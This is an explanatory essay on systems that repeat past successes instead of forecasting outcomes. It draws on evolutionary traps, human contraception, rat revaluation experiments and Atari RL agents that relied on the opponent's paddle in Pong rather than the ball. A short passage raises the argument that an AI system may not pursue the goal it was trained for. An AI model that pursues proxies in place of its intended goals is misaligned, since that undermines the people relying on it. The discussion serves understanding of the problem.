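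Some bacteria seem to insure themselves against future changes in their environment. Max Planck Society's *Bacteria expect the unexpected* (2009) reports that a strain of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, kept in rapidly changing conditions, evolved to produce varied offspring, some of them badly suited to the conditions they were born into. *E. coli* may do something similar with sugar. Steinberg (2012), in *Bet-hedging in the evolutionarily-conditioned response of Escherichia coli towards sugars*, found that cells vary much more in how strongly they activate their maltose genes in response to lactose than in response to maltose itself. He cautiously suggests that this variation limits the waste when maltose does not follow. Neither case needs foresight, because conditions had already changed repeatedly, and lineages that produced only one kind of offspring did badly when they did.

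Selection also cannot stop a trait that spreads while harming the population. The biologist W. D. Hamilton described an example in 1967. Normally half of a male's sperm carry an X chromosome and produce daughters, and half carry a Y and produce sons. In his example, a mutant Y disables the sperm carrying an X, so a male with this Y has only sons, and all of them inherit it. If he has as many offspring as other males, he passes on his Y twice as often as they do, so the ratio of mutant to normal Y chromosomes doubles each generation.

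Suppose that a population begins with 1,000 females and 1,000 males, one of which carries the mutant Y, and that each female has two offspring. Half of the males carry the mutant by the tenth generation. It continues to spread until the population dies out, with the expected number of females falling below one by the fifteenth generation. In nature, genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress such a chromosome may spread soon enough to prevent extinction, because daughters leave more descendants than sons, on average, when females are scarce. But these genes also spread because of their present effects, and a suitable one may not exist.

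### Do organisms maximise fitness?

Biologists nevertheless often ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its fitness, and they predict a good deal of behaviour this way. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify this approach mathematically. Starting from Price's equation, he proves links between changes in gene frequency and an imaginary individual choosing the best of its available options. If every individual does as well as it could, selection produces no expected change in gene frequencies, and no available variant could do better. If individuals differ in how well they do, genes associated with doing better are expected to spread. The imaginary individual maximises its fitness or, when its actions affect relatives, its inclusive fitness.

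Despite these results, a population may never reach the state in which everyone does as well as possible. Sickle-cell disease is an example. One copy of the sickle-cell variant gives some protection against malaria, but two copies cause a serious illness. Suppose that people with no copy leave 10% fewer offspring than people with one, and people with two copies leave 90% fewer. Selection then settles when the variant makes up 10% of the copies of the gene, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1. At that point 18% of people are born with the best combination, 81% have no protection and 1% have the disease. Selection can't improve on this, because parents who each have one copy can have children with none or two.

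In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha accepts that an organism can justifiably be treated as an agent with a goal, but only if its traits have evolved to work towards the same end, which he calls unity of purpose. The mutant Y violates this condition because it spreads at the expense of other genes in the same male. Okasha is more doubtful about treating natural selection itself as an agent, which matters for Arbital's description of selection as a pseudoconsequentialist process. Selection gives squirrels appetites that look chosen for the sake of offspring, but it can also drive a population to extinction by spreading a mutant chromosome, so it is hard to say what its goal would be. Selection need not even increase average fitness. In the model in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, crowding reduces every individual's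 growth rate equally, so a population can adapt without growing any faster.

Selection still meets Arbital's definition, which requires the resemblance only "in some ways". The fitness maximiser is best treated as a useful approximation for organisms whose genes mostly benefit from the same outcomes and that live in an environment like the one they evolved in.

### Evolutionary traps

Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when a change in the environment makes a once-reliable cue lead animals to bad choices. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described Australian jewel beetles whose males tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, brown and shiny, with small dimples on their wing cases, and the bottles were brown and shiny with rows of small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour six males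 had mounted them. The males did not leave until someone removed them. Before bottles existed, a male that approached anything large, brown, shiny and dimpled would almost always have found a female, so selection would have favoured a more careful test only weakly.

Some insects that lay their eggs in water find it by the horizontally polarised light that its surface reflects. Dark, smooth solar panels polarise light even more strongly. Gábor Horváth and colleagues reported in 2010 that mayflies and other insects tried to lay eggs over solar panels more often than over water, where the eggs could have survived. Dividing the panels with white lines, which break up the polarised reflection, made them 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. The insects were following the polarised light, which is only one feature of water.

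Selection can also adapt a population to present conditions in a way that leaves it unable to survive when they change. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan (2018) followed butterflies in a Nevada meadow where cattle ranching had introduced a European weed. Caterpillars survived better on the weed than on their native food plant, and the butterflies evolved until they depended on the weed completely. Then the ranchers removed the cattle. Tall grass grew around the weed and shaded it, the caterpillars became too cold, and the population died out. Butterflies that still used the native plant later recolonised the meadow. Until the cattle left, laying eggs on the weed had produced more offspring. A planner who knew the cattle might leave could have kept some eggs on the native plant, but selection could not respond to that possibility in advance.

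### Lagging behind a moving optimum

The beetles and mayflies met an abrupt change. A gradual one has a different effect, which a simple model can describe. Suppose that the best value of some trait, such as body length, moves at a steady rate k per generation. Individuals near the best value leave the most offspring, and the number falls off in a bell-shaped curve on either side. Let V be the total width of selection, measured in squared units of the trait. A large V means that being the wrong size does little harm. Let G be the heritable variance, the part of the variation in the trait that offspring inherit. The population's average then moves each generation by

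change = G × (distance from the optimum) / V.

At first the optimum moves away faster than the average can follow. But the further behind the population falls, the more strongly selection pushes it, until it moves at the same speed as the optimum. From then on the lag is constant:

lag = k × V / G.

If V is 20, G is 0.5 and the optimum moves by 0.05 units per generation, the lag is 0.05 × 20 / 0.5 = 2 units. A population that starts at the optimum falls one unit behind in about 28 generations and gets within 5% of the full lag after about 120.

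In *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) credit this constant lag to a 1993 paper by Michael Lynch and Russell Lande. The formula also follows from equations that Lynch, Gabriel and Wood (1991) gave for plankton in *Adaptive and demographic responses of plankton populations to environmental change*. In their continuous-time version, V includes only the width of the curve that relates the trait to reproduction. For separate generations, V must also include the variance of the trait, as it does in *Global change, life‐history complexity and the potential for evolutionary rescue*.

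Dividing the lag by the rate of change gives V / G, or 40 generations in this example, so the population's average trait is always where the optimum was 40 generations earlier. A faster change increases the lag in units of the trait but not in time. Lynch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for environments that change in cycles, such as the seasons. The average trait keeps increasing for a while after the optimum starts to fall, and it matches past conditions better than present ones.

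Being 2 units behind multiplies the number of offspring by exp(−2² / (2 × 20)), a loss of about 10%. If the optimum moves twice as fast, the lag is 4 units and the loss is about 33%. A population that could grow by 65% per generation at the optimum can only just maintain its numbers when the optimum moves about 0.11 units per generation. If the optimum moves faster than this, the population shrinks until it dies out, even though it is adapting as fast as the optimum moves.

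Weaker selection increases the total loss, from about 10% to 18% when V is 40 instead of 20. Being one unit away from the optimum does less harm, but the lag doubles. Kopp and Matuszewski explain that on a flatter curve the population has to fall further behind before selection is strong enough to move it at the necessary speed.

The model assumes that the heritable variance stays constant and that individuals can't adjust their own development. If they can, their traits may follow the optimum more closely. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, show that a population survives faster change if the environment directly alters individuals' traits in the direction that selection favours, unless the ability to adjust itself lowers fitness too much. Past selection produced this ability, so it helps only if the environment affects survival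 in roughly the way it used to.

*Large-effect loci mediate rapid adaptation of salmon body size after river regulation* describes a real lag in the river Eira, where the best body mass for a salmon depended on how much water flowed in summer. After people altered the flow, the average mass lagged behind the estimated optimum until the late 1980s, about six salmon generations later. The timing is an estimate because the optimum was inferred from a statistical model, which explained 65% of the yearly variation in average mass. Six generations is fast compared with the 40 in the example, partly because two genes had large effects on size.

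### Birth control

Birth control is a much more sudden change. For almost all of human history, people who wanted sex tended to have children whether or not they wanted them, so selection could favour a desire for sex even without a desire for children. As *Thou Art Godshatter* puts it, human brains do not check whether sex is likely to produce a child before making it pleasurable. Effective contraceptives therefore allow people to enjoy sex without having children.

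Natural selection couldn't have prepared people for modern contraceptives. Before condoms existed, an inborn dislike of them would not have affected how many children anyone had, so selection could not have favoured it. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, only two or three generations ago.

People with a general desire to leave as many descendants as possible would have needed no special preparation for contraceptives. They would have seen at once that the pill defeated their purpose, much as the driver in an earlier example put back the car keys on hearing about the earthquake. One reason Yudkowsky gives for why selection didn't produce this desire is that nobody had a concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and a person who wanted to maximise it without knowing what promotes it would have done badly. He admits that this isn't decisive, because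 in principle genes could have supplied the knowledge along with the desire. People would then be born knowing that fatty food usually helps them to have descendants, and would stop eating it if they learned that it no longer did.

His other reason is that animals learned from rewards such as food and sex for millions of years before any of them could plan across many subjects. When human ancestors acquired that ability, they used it to plan how to get the rewards they already sought. This needed only a small change to the brain. Replacing all those rewards with a single goal, and supplying the knowledge needed to pursue it, would have taken many coordinated changes, most of them useless or harmful without the others. Yudkowsky offers no data for this history, but it fits what selection can and can't do. It also explains why humans care about many things that were once correlated with reproduction,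 including friendship, status and the taste of sugar.

Most people do want children and love the ones they have, so the argument has limits. But they also want other things, and contraceptives allow them to put those first.

#### Selection since contraception

Natural selection still acts on humans, but contraception has changed which traits lead to children. Wanting sex matters less than it did, while wanting a large family, or starting one early, probably matters more.

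Some evidence suggests that this kind of selection is happening. Sean Byars and colleagues (2010) studied women in a long-term health study that began in Framingham, Massachusetts, in 1948. Women who had their first child earlier, or reached menopause later, tended to have more children. The researchers estimated how heritable these traits are from the resemblance between relatives. They predicted that after ten generations, selection would make the average woman have her first child about five months earlier and reach menopause about ten months later. Felix Tropf and colleagues (2015) analysed the DNA of women in Britain and the Netherlands. Common genetic variants accounted for about 10% of the differences in number of children and 15% of those in age at first birth, and variants associated with an earlier first birth tended to be associated with more children.

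A rough calculation indicates how fast such selection could work. Suppose that women have two children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and that a tenth of the variance is heritable. Selection then raises the average by 0.1 × 1.3² / 2, or about 0.08 children per generation, if nothing else changes. Over three generations, the increase is about a quarter of a child. The number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in the early 1960s to a little over two. Contraception is only one cause of this fall, along with schooling, lower child mortality and the cost of raising children, but the fall has clearly outpaced any response to selection. In Tropf and colleagues' data, the genetic variants associated with an early first birth are also associated with larger families, yet women in both countries have been having their first child later and later.

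If nothing else changed, selection might eventually raise birth rates again. An increase of 0.08 children per woman per generation would add nearly one child per woman over ten generations, or about 250 years. But the social causes of family size are unlikely to stay the same for that long. The genetic variants that promote large families may also have different effects in different societies, so even the predicted direction of change is uncertain.

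#### Have humans failed by evolution's standard?

Some people object that birth control is a poor example of failure, because humans have been very successful at reproducing. The human population has grown from perhaps a few million before farming began to more than eight billion now. Jacob Cannell made this argument on the forum LessWrong in 2023, against writers who use human evolution to show that an AI system may not pursue the goal it was trained for. In his view, the desires evolution gave humans have served their genes very well.

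The objection is right about the past. The planning that produced contraceptives also produced agriculture and medicine, which have so far added far more people than contraception has prevented, so humans have not simply abandoned reproduction.

But a large population doesn't show that people aim at fitness. Selection compares variants within a population, and a species can become more numerous because food is plentiful, whatever its members want. A better test is what people do when they can easily increase their fitness. A man who wanted above all to leave copies of his genes would be eager to donate sperm, since he could have many children and let other people pay to raise them. Few men who could donate do so. In some rich countries, people now have far fewer children than are needed to replace them. South Korea's fertility rate in 2023 was about 0.72 children per woman, when about 2.1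 are needed to keep a population steady without immigration. If that rate continued, each generation would be roughly a third the size of the one before, even though the country could afford to feed many more children.

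## Reinforcement learning and habit

A rat that has learned a maze may be predicting where each turn leads, or only repeating turns that were rewarded before. Reinforcement learning has an exact version of each method. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the maze stays the same, so an experimenter has to change something to tell them apart.

### Two ways to value an action

Model-free learning adjusts behaviour from received reward without learning what each action causes. In Q-learning, for example, each attempt moves the action's cached value Q part of the way towards the reward r that followed:

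new Q = Q + α × (r − Q).

The learning rate α sets how far the value moves with each update. If pressing a lever always brings food worth 1 and α is 0.1, the value rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first press and 0.19 after the second, and passes 0.99 after the 44th. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) calls such values "free-floating", because a value of 1 could have come from either pellets or sugar water.

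Most turns in a maze bring no food directly, so the learner also has to use the value of the place it reaches next:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × V(s′) − Q(s, a)).

Here s is a place, a is the turn taken there, s′ is the place that turn led to, and V(s′) is the highest cached value among the turns available at s′. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. On the first successful run, only the last turn gains value. On the next run, the turn before it gains some too, because it leads to a place that now has value. Value therefore spreads back from the food by one turn per run.

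A model-based learner instead learns where each action leads and what reward is there, and it works out the value when it has to choose:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (R(s′) + γ × V(s′)), summed over all places s′.

The forecast is P(s′ | s, a), the probability that turn a leads from s to s′, and R(s′) is the reward at s′. The learner calculates V(s′) in the same way from the places beyond s′, and so on to the end of the maze.

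Suppose that turning left at the start of a maze takes a rat to a junction from which it can reach food worth 1, and turning right takes it to a junction from which it can reach food worth 0.5. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. After long training, a model-free learner's cached values at the start are 0.9 for left and 0.45 for right. A model-based learner gets the same values by multiplying the best reward it can reach after each turn by 0.9. Both learners turn left on every run, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their routes.

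*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that a model-free learner only looks up its values in a table, while a model-based learner searches through possible futures. The search takes more computation but makes the learner more flexible. For example, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language-Guided World Models* that adding a slippery floor to a robot's world model can make it more careful in every task at once, whereas a robot without a model would have to adapt to the floor separately in each task.

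### A lever that stops paying

Suppose a rat can press a lever, an action with a cached value of 1, or do something else worth 0.5, and its learning rate is 0.1. An experimenter makes the lever's food worthless, perhaps by making the rat ill after it eats the same food in another cage. The rat has not touched the lever since, so the cached value is still 1 and the first press is as likely as before. Each press now brings a reward of 0, which multiplies the cached value by 0.9. The value takes seven presses to fall below 0.5, the value of the alternative. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would take 69 presses.

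A model-based learner has learned that the lever delivers this food, which it now rates at 0. It compares 0 with 0.5 and does not press even once.

The delay can be longer in a maze, because a drop in value spreads back one turn at a time, just as a rise does. If the food worth 1 disappears from the maze described above, a model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.1 makes 17 runs without finding food before it first turns right at the start. A model-based learner that has seen the empty food dish once turns right on the next run.

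Psychologists use this difference in revaluation tests. They change the value of an outcome, or the path to it, and see whether behaviour changes before the animal has tried the action again. The timing matters because both kinds of learner eventually stop pressing a lever that goes unrewarded. The experimenter usually delivers no food during the test, so the animal cannot learn from experience that pressing now brings bad food. Psychologists call behaviour that passes the test goal-directed and behaviour that fails it habitual.

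### What rats do

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the classic maze experiment in 1930. Hungry rats ran a maze of 14 T-shaped units once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout without reward and began to use that knowledge when they had a reason to, which is known as latent learning.

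The simple model-free learner described above could not have done this. Its value estimates spread back one turn per run, so food at the end of 14 turns would not affect the first turn until the fourteenth rewarded run. Another kind of model-free learner credits every turn of a run that ends in food, so it could improve faster. If rats learned that way, the group with food from the start should also have mastered the maze after one run, but its errors fell only gradually. A weaker objection is that leaving the maze may have been a reward, since the unfed rats improved a little even before day 11, but that might explain only their slow improvement and not the sudden one.

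A rat in a maze is a doubtful example of a pseudoconsequentialist, because at least some maze rats seem to learn where things are as well as which turns have been rewarded.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free, whether or not they pressed. After the rats had eaten one of the foods, the researchers gave them an injection that caused nausea. Later, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Rats pressed less if they had learned to dislike the earned food than if they had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The rats must have kept some record of which food pressing the lever produced.

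In a follow-up the next year, Adams found that more training made rats' lever pressing less sensitive to whether the food was still good. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food was bad, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as rats for which the food was still good.

One explanation is that control passes from a planner to cached values. Dayan and Berridge describe a proposal that the brain relies on whichever method is less uncertain. A planner makes good use of a few trials, but its long calculations introduce errors. Cached values need almost no calculation but many trials. With a learning rate of 0.1, a cached value reaches only 41% of its final level after five rewarded presses, but more than 99% after fifty. On this view, a planner is the better guide early in training, but later its extra calculation brings little benefit. Arbital's description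 of a system that repeats what worked would then fit the same rat after 500 presses but not after 100.

### The two-step task

Researchers can devalue a food only once or twice with each animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which almost every trial is a small revaluation test. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials. On every trial they chose between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A led to screen a 70% of the time and to screen b otherwise, while choosing B led to screen b 70% of the time and to screen a otherwise. On the screen they reached, they chose between two more symbols, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so there was always something new to learn.

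Trials in which a rare transition leads to a win distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose that a learner values both screens at 0.5, chooses A, reaches screen b by the rare transition and wins, which raises the value of screen b to 0.75. A model-free learner that credits the first choice with the win now values A at 0.75 and B at 0.5, so it chooses A again. A model-based learner calculates that A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. It switches to B because B is more likely to lead back to screen b, where it won.

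People used both methods. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as a model-free learner would (p < 0.00000001). But the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare (p < 0.00005), which would not happen if people merely repeated rewarded choices. Of the 17 participants, 14 showed the effect of winning, ten showed the dependence on the transition, and seven showed both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% for cached values and 39% for planned ones. *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations* reports the same pattern in a later sample, with a weight of 0.55 for winning and 0.20 for its interaction with the transition.

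#### Habits that imitate planning

A person gains little from planning in this task. In simulations reported in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), a planner won on 55.7% of trials, a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, and random choice on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also concludes from simulations that planning brings no advantage here. People who have been told in advance how the task works may plan anyway, but an animal probably won't. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simplified version suited to animals, with a single action on each second screen, common transitions 80% of the time, and chances of reward that switch between 80% and 20% in blocks. In this version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

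The simplified version makes planning worthwhile, but a learner that doesn't plan can also more easily appear to. The simple model-free learner ignores transitions, yet its choices now seem to take them into account. When its cached values differ widely, it has usually found the better action and is likely to repeat it whatever happens next. The better action also leads more often to a win after a common transition or a loss after a rare one, and these are exactly the trials after which a planner would repeat its choice. Akam and colleagues removed this false signal by accounting separately for the tendency to repeat correct choices.

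A cleverer habit survives that correction. It treats the end of one trial as a cue for the next:

- After a win on screen a or a loss on screen b, choose A.
- After a win on screen b or a loss on screen a, choose B.

A learner can acquire these rules from reward alone, by storing separate values for A and B after each of the four possible endings of the previous trial. It then switches to B after a rare transition to screen b and a win, as a planner would, although it has not learned that B usually leads to screen b. In Akam and colleagues' simulations it also won more often than the ordinary model-free learners. Its choices depend only on the last trial, whereas a planner's reflect several past trials, so the two can be distinguished by testing whether earlier trials affect choice.

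Akam and colleagues' last imitator is harder to distinguish from a planner. It estimates from its wins and losses which screen is currently more likely to give a reward, then follows a fixed rule: choose A if the better screen is a, and B if it is b. It does not evaluate actions by where they lead, yet it won about as often as the planner, and its choices depended on earlier trials in much the same way. Only a detailed comparison of how well each model fitted the choices could distinguish the two.

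These imitations barely weaken the result of Daw and colleagues, since the false signal was very small in the original task and the rule that uses the last trial as a cue produced only a weak one. They matter more for animals that practise for a long time. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes rats that adopt a planning strategy in a task with 80% common transitions, one action at the second step and reward probabilities that reverse between 80% and 20%. This task is almost identical to the simplified version, so choices that look planned are weaker evidence of planning than they would be in the original task.

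A better test changes where the first choices lead. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* used a version of the task in which a signal shows when the transitions have reversed. A planner that understands the signal can swap A and B at once. An agent with a fixed rule of choosing B after a win on screen b will choose wrongly until new rewards and losses correct the rule.

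### The successor representation

Some learners pass one kind of revaluation test and fail another. The best-known example uses the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. For each pair of places it stores M(s, s′), the number of times the learner can expect to visit s′ after starting from s and behaving as usual, with later visits counting for less. The value of a place is then

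V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′), summed over all places s′.

The learner can acquire M the way it acquires cached values, by comparing what it expected with what happened next, but it predicts visits instead of rewards. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* notes that such a learner relearns values quickly when rewards change, much as a model-based learner would, even though its learning can be model-free.

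A design described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* shows its limits. Suppose that somebody sees picture A, then B, then C, and receives $10. They also see X, then Y, then Z, and receive $1. In the next phase the sequences start at B and Y, so the person never sees A or X. One of two things changes:

- In reward revaluation, the sequence from B to C now ends with $1 and the one from Y to Z with $10.
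- In transition revaluation, B now leads to Z and $1, and Y leads to C and $10.

Finally, the person chooses between starting at A and starting at X. In both cases X is now better.

A learner with only cached values chooses A both times, because nothing has happened at A to change its value. A planner chooses X both times, because it remembers that A leads to B and has just seen where B leads. A learner that uses the successor representation chooses correctly only when the rewards have changed. Its entry for A still indicates a visit to C, so if C is now worth $1, the value of A falls to $1 at once. But if C is still worth $10 and B no longer leads there, the learner keeps valuing A at $10 until it goes through A again, or replays the old experience in memory and corrects the entry.

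Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested this in people in 2017. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites their experiments as evidence that people have difficulty when the path changes or when the best choice along the way changes, and reports that they call this a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". The second difficulty arises because M is based on the learner's usual behaviour, so if a neglected side path suddenly leads to a large reward, the expected number of visits to it in M is still low.

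An imperfect planner could produce the same pattern. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* tested 130 light drinkers on all three kinds of change and compared their choices with those of several simulated learners, including a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. After B leads to Z once, this planner gives the new path a probability of 0.3. After the second time, the probability rises to 0.51, just enough to change its preference. So it adjusts to new rewards almost at once and to new paths more slowly, although it plans every choice. To distinguish it from the successor representation, an experimenter could show people the changed path many more times. The planner would eventually choose X, but a learner using the successor representation would not, unless it replayed A from memory.

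Latent learning may not require a planner either. A rat that wandered through Tolman and Honzik's maze for ten days without food could have learned M as it explored. Finding food once would then have given every earlier place a value. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning this way. Because M reflects what the rat usually did, rats that explored the same maze differently should benefit differently from the first meal.

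The successor representation does involve a forecast, but mainly of where the learner's usual behaviour leads. Passing a test with changed rewards therefore shows that a system keeps some record of what follows its actions, but not that it can work out the effects of a changed path.

### Salt that rats had only disliked

A rat can start to want something it has only ever found disgusting. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, trained 12 rats with a metal lever that slid out of the wall with a sound, just before a solution three times as salty as seawater squirted into their mouths. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

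After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats drugs that imitate the signals of a severe salt shortage, which none of them had ever experienced. The next day the salt lever appeared without salt. The rats went to it the first time they saw it that day, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Five days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the attraction had mostly gone.

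A cached value does not predict this. All of the rats' experience with the salt lever had been bad, so its value should have stayed negative until they tasted salt in the new state and liked it. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats used a kind of model. The lever made them expect saltiness, and their bodies immediately supplied a new value for it. Natural selection probably gave them this ability, because wild animals often run short of salt.

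*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* offers a formula for the change. In Robinson and Berridge's version, the brain adds log κ to the learned value of a cue, where κ depends on the state of the body. In the usual state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and nothing changes. A large enough κ turns a learned value of −2 into a positive one. But a value of −2 could have come from either salt or an electric shock. To raise the value of the salt lever alone, κ has to depend on which taste the lever predicts, so the formula still needs a record of the outcome.

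That record could be as simple as a separate value for each type of reward. *Reward Bases* proposes that a learner keeps such values and weights them by current need. If the salt lever has a salt value of 1, and the weight on salt changes from −1 to +1 when the body runs short of salt, the lever's total value changes from −1 to +1 with no further learning. The salt experiment rules out a single cached value, but it is consistent with a set of values like this, which is not a model of what actions cause.

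The rats apparently expected salt, and the expectation made the lever attractive. But they did not approach it because of what approaching would bring about, so they were not planning in the sense that matters for consequentialist cognition. Dayan and Berridge point out that approaching the lever gained them nothing. The lever was not salty, and pressing it had never produced salt, so an animal that chose actions by their forecast results would have had no reason to chew on it.

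The results are less clear when rats have to work for salt. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats newly short of salt failed to choose the action that had produced it until they had tasted salt in that state. In other experiments, such rats immediately pressed a lever associated with salt. If the failures are typical, a rat may predict that an action will bring salt but still value the salt by its memory of how bad it tasted. So a real planner can fail a revaluation test too, if its estimate of the outcome's value is out of date.

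### Whether the division holds

The two calculations are different, but it is less certain that the brain has a separate system for each. Daw and colleagues scanned participants during the two-step task and examined the ventral striatum, where researchers had thought activity reflected only model-free prediction errors. They found that it also reflected planned values. This effect was larger in people whose choices showed more planning, although with 17 participants the link was not strong (p = 0.027). Daw and colleagues took the results as evidence against a separate model-free learner and suggested a more integrated arrangement.

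Another doubt is about what a habit is. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* sets out two competing accounts, in which people either repeat an action because it has a high cached value or have joined several actions into a sequence that runs as a unit once it starts. A well-trained rat might go to the lever, press it and check the food tray, with each movement following the last. It would then fail a revaluation test in the middle of the sequence even though its lever press had no cached value, and it might have planned whether to start the sequence. A commuter makes a similar mistake after deciding to drive to a friend's house but absent-mindedly taking the turning for work.

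*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* tries to explain the division between habit and planning by a general preference for simple rules. Under this principle, the best rule is the one with the shortest total description, counting both the rule itself and everything it gets wrong. A habit has a short description but makes mistakes when circumstances change, while a plan that takes more of the task into account makes fewer mistakes but needs a longer description. If this is right, the division comes from a trade-off that any efficient learner faces, and there may be many degrees between habit and planning.

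The effect of long training is also less reliable in people than the early rat experiments suggest. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which training people for longer failed to produce habits. Laboratory training may be too short to compete with the habits of ordinary life, or people may plan more readily than rats when they know someone is testing them.

The two-step task, the usual measure of planning, can fail to detect it. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* compared patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain with patients who had damage elsewhere and with healthy people. The first group planned less well in Four-in-a-Row, a board game, and searched less far ahead. In the two-step task, no group showed evidence of model-based planning, not even the healthy people,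 although all did better than chance. A person who thinks several moves ahead in a board game may repeat whatever was last rewarded when a task offers almost no extra reward for planning.

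## Trained networks in changed environments

Arbital's Pong player repeats whatever won before, which works only as long as Pong stays the same. Researchers have tested real Pong-playing networks in altered versions of the game. Most of them went from winning to losing after a change that should have made the game no harder.

### Pong with an idle opponent

In the Atari version of Pong, the opponent is a simple program that keeps moving its paddle towards the height of the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a correlation of more than 99% between the paddle's height and the ball's. An agent can therefore play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The paddle may be easier to follow, because the ball flickers on the screen.

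The researchers noticed this in agents they had designed to be readable. Such an agent lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them such as distances, and chooses a move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Nobody can read an ordinary deep network this way, so the researchers tested both kinds of agent by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both dropped to about the level of random play.

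Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect a network's output, had not revealed this. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a player following the ball.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised the possibility of this problem, which Delfosse and colleagues describe as previously unknown. In the paper's home-made version of Pong, one opponent moved at random whenever the ball was heading for the agent. This opponent was surprisingly hard to beat, and the agent still could not score above 15 points after 10,000 rounds of training. The paper suggested that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball is.

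Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested more training methods in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered Atari games, by changing values in the games' memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The agents had learned on the ordinary game and could not learn further during the test. The scores below are points won minus points lost, and can range from −21 to 21. DQN and its variants M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 learn the values of actions, as Q-learning does, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the probabilities of actions.

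| Training method | Ordinary Pong | Idle opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

IMPALA lost only three points, so reliance on the opponent's paddle isn't inevitable. It was also weaker than most of the others at ordinary Pong, and it used a different network, so the scores don't show why it lost so few.

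For past effects to stand in for a forecast, cues must still indicate the right situation. Of the five conditions, this is the one that failed here. Moving the paddle to meet the ball still won points, but the opponent's paddle no longer indicated where the ball was. Feedback had also stopped, so the agents could not correct the mistake.

When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects their interpretable agents could use, the agents learned a better policy, which worked in both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. Ordinary training had done little to favour policies that relied on the ball over those that relied on the opponent.

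### Easier games and lower scores

Blüml and colleagues looked mainly for changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same, because an agent that fails at a harder game may fail only because of the added difficulty. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. With all the cars stopped, crossing should be trivial, but DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8. IMPALA's rose slightly, from 33 to 35.

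A large visible change can affect a network's score less than a small one. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Networks trained with PPO scored about the same with all the bricks coloured red (413) as in the original game (391), but scored only 4 when the paddle and ball were coloured red. Apparently they no longer recognised the ball or the paddle.

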